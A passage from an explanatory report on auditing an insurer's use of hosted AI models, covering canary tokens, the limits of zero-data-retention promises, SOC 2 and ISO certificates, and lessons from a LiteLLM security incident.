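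The insurer could plant its own canaries with little effort, but a few would probably miss a brief theft. If attackers copy traffic for half an hour, they have about a 2% chance of capturing a canary sent once a day and a 50% chance of capturing one sent every hour. Canaries also detect only the use of the bait, so a provider that quietly keeps every prompt on a well-guarded disk would pass the test.

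### What "zero data retention" covers

Zero data retention means different things at different companies, so an auditor has to read each company's promise before testing it. Mistral's *Zero data retention* limits the promise to requests that the service can answer without storing anything afterwards. OpenAI's documentation lists the features that may still store data with zero retention switched on. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* adds that the company keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material, which it is legally required to report.

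The newest models may not be available on these terms. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The insurer could therefore lose a protection by switching to a better model.

A developer using the OpenRouter gateway can demand zero retention for a single request, but according to OpenRouter's documentation, the effect depends on an account setting. By default, an ordinary account also accepts providers that keep data for safety checks, while a large business account doesn't. The auditors should check the account's settings as well as the insurer's code, and send a few requests to see which providers answer.

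### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Most providers offer customers a certificate instead of an audit. For a SOC 2 report, a type defined by the American accountants' institute AICPA, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls, meaning rules or mechanisms such as "staff who leave lose their access within a day". A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and gives the results of the accountants' tests.

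Security is the only subject that every SOC 2 report must cover. Confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a report may omit the deletion of prompts. A company can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report. In that case, the auditor of a provider like Fireworks would not have tested the outside cloud company through which the second intruder came. The insurer should therefore read the full report, in particular the dates, the list of excluded suppliers and any failed tests, none of which appear on a website badge.

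An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an accredited body has checked how a company manages information security. The company has to identify its risks, decide how to deal with them and review the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks each year, and applies only to the offices and services it names. ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI systems.

These documents are good evidence that a company has someone responsible for security and written procedures for replacing keys or reporting a breach. Producing them doesn't normally involve reading an inference server's code, so a company could hold all of them while running a version of SGLang with no administrator password. To check for faults like this, the insurer has to ask for the report of a recent technical test of the service it uses, including the test's scope and unresolved findings. Some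 providers will show this only under a confidentiality agreement, and some will refuse.

### One date and one scope

After the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM's maintainers hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and the security company Veria Labs to test the software. Within days they reported that the last 20 releases showed no sign of compromise and that, as far as they could tell, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. Yet version 1.82.6 contained CVE-2026-42208, the flaw in how the gateway checks keys. The flaw was an ordinary mistake, and the reviewers, under great time pressure, had been looking mainly for malicious code.

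Even a perfect review in March could not have found the master key that let the next intruder in, because nobody published it until May 27. The insurer's audit is similarly limited to the stack as it was in December. It excludes the provider's machines, and the next LiteLLM upgrade or model change may undo some of the work.

Repeating the whole audit every month would cost far too much, but parts of it are easy to automate. The insurer can check the versions it runs against new CVEs every day, and repeat the port test and the two-account test after each upgrade or change to the cache. Twice a year, it can rehearse replacing a key. People have to do the mapping and the code review, which are worth repeating once a year or whenever the insurer adds a new provider, gateway or type of data.
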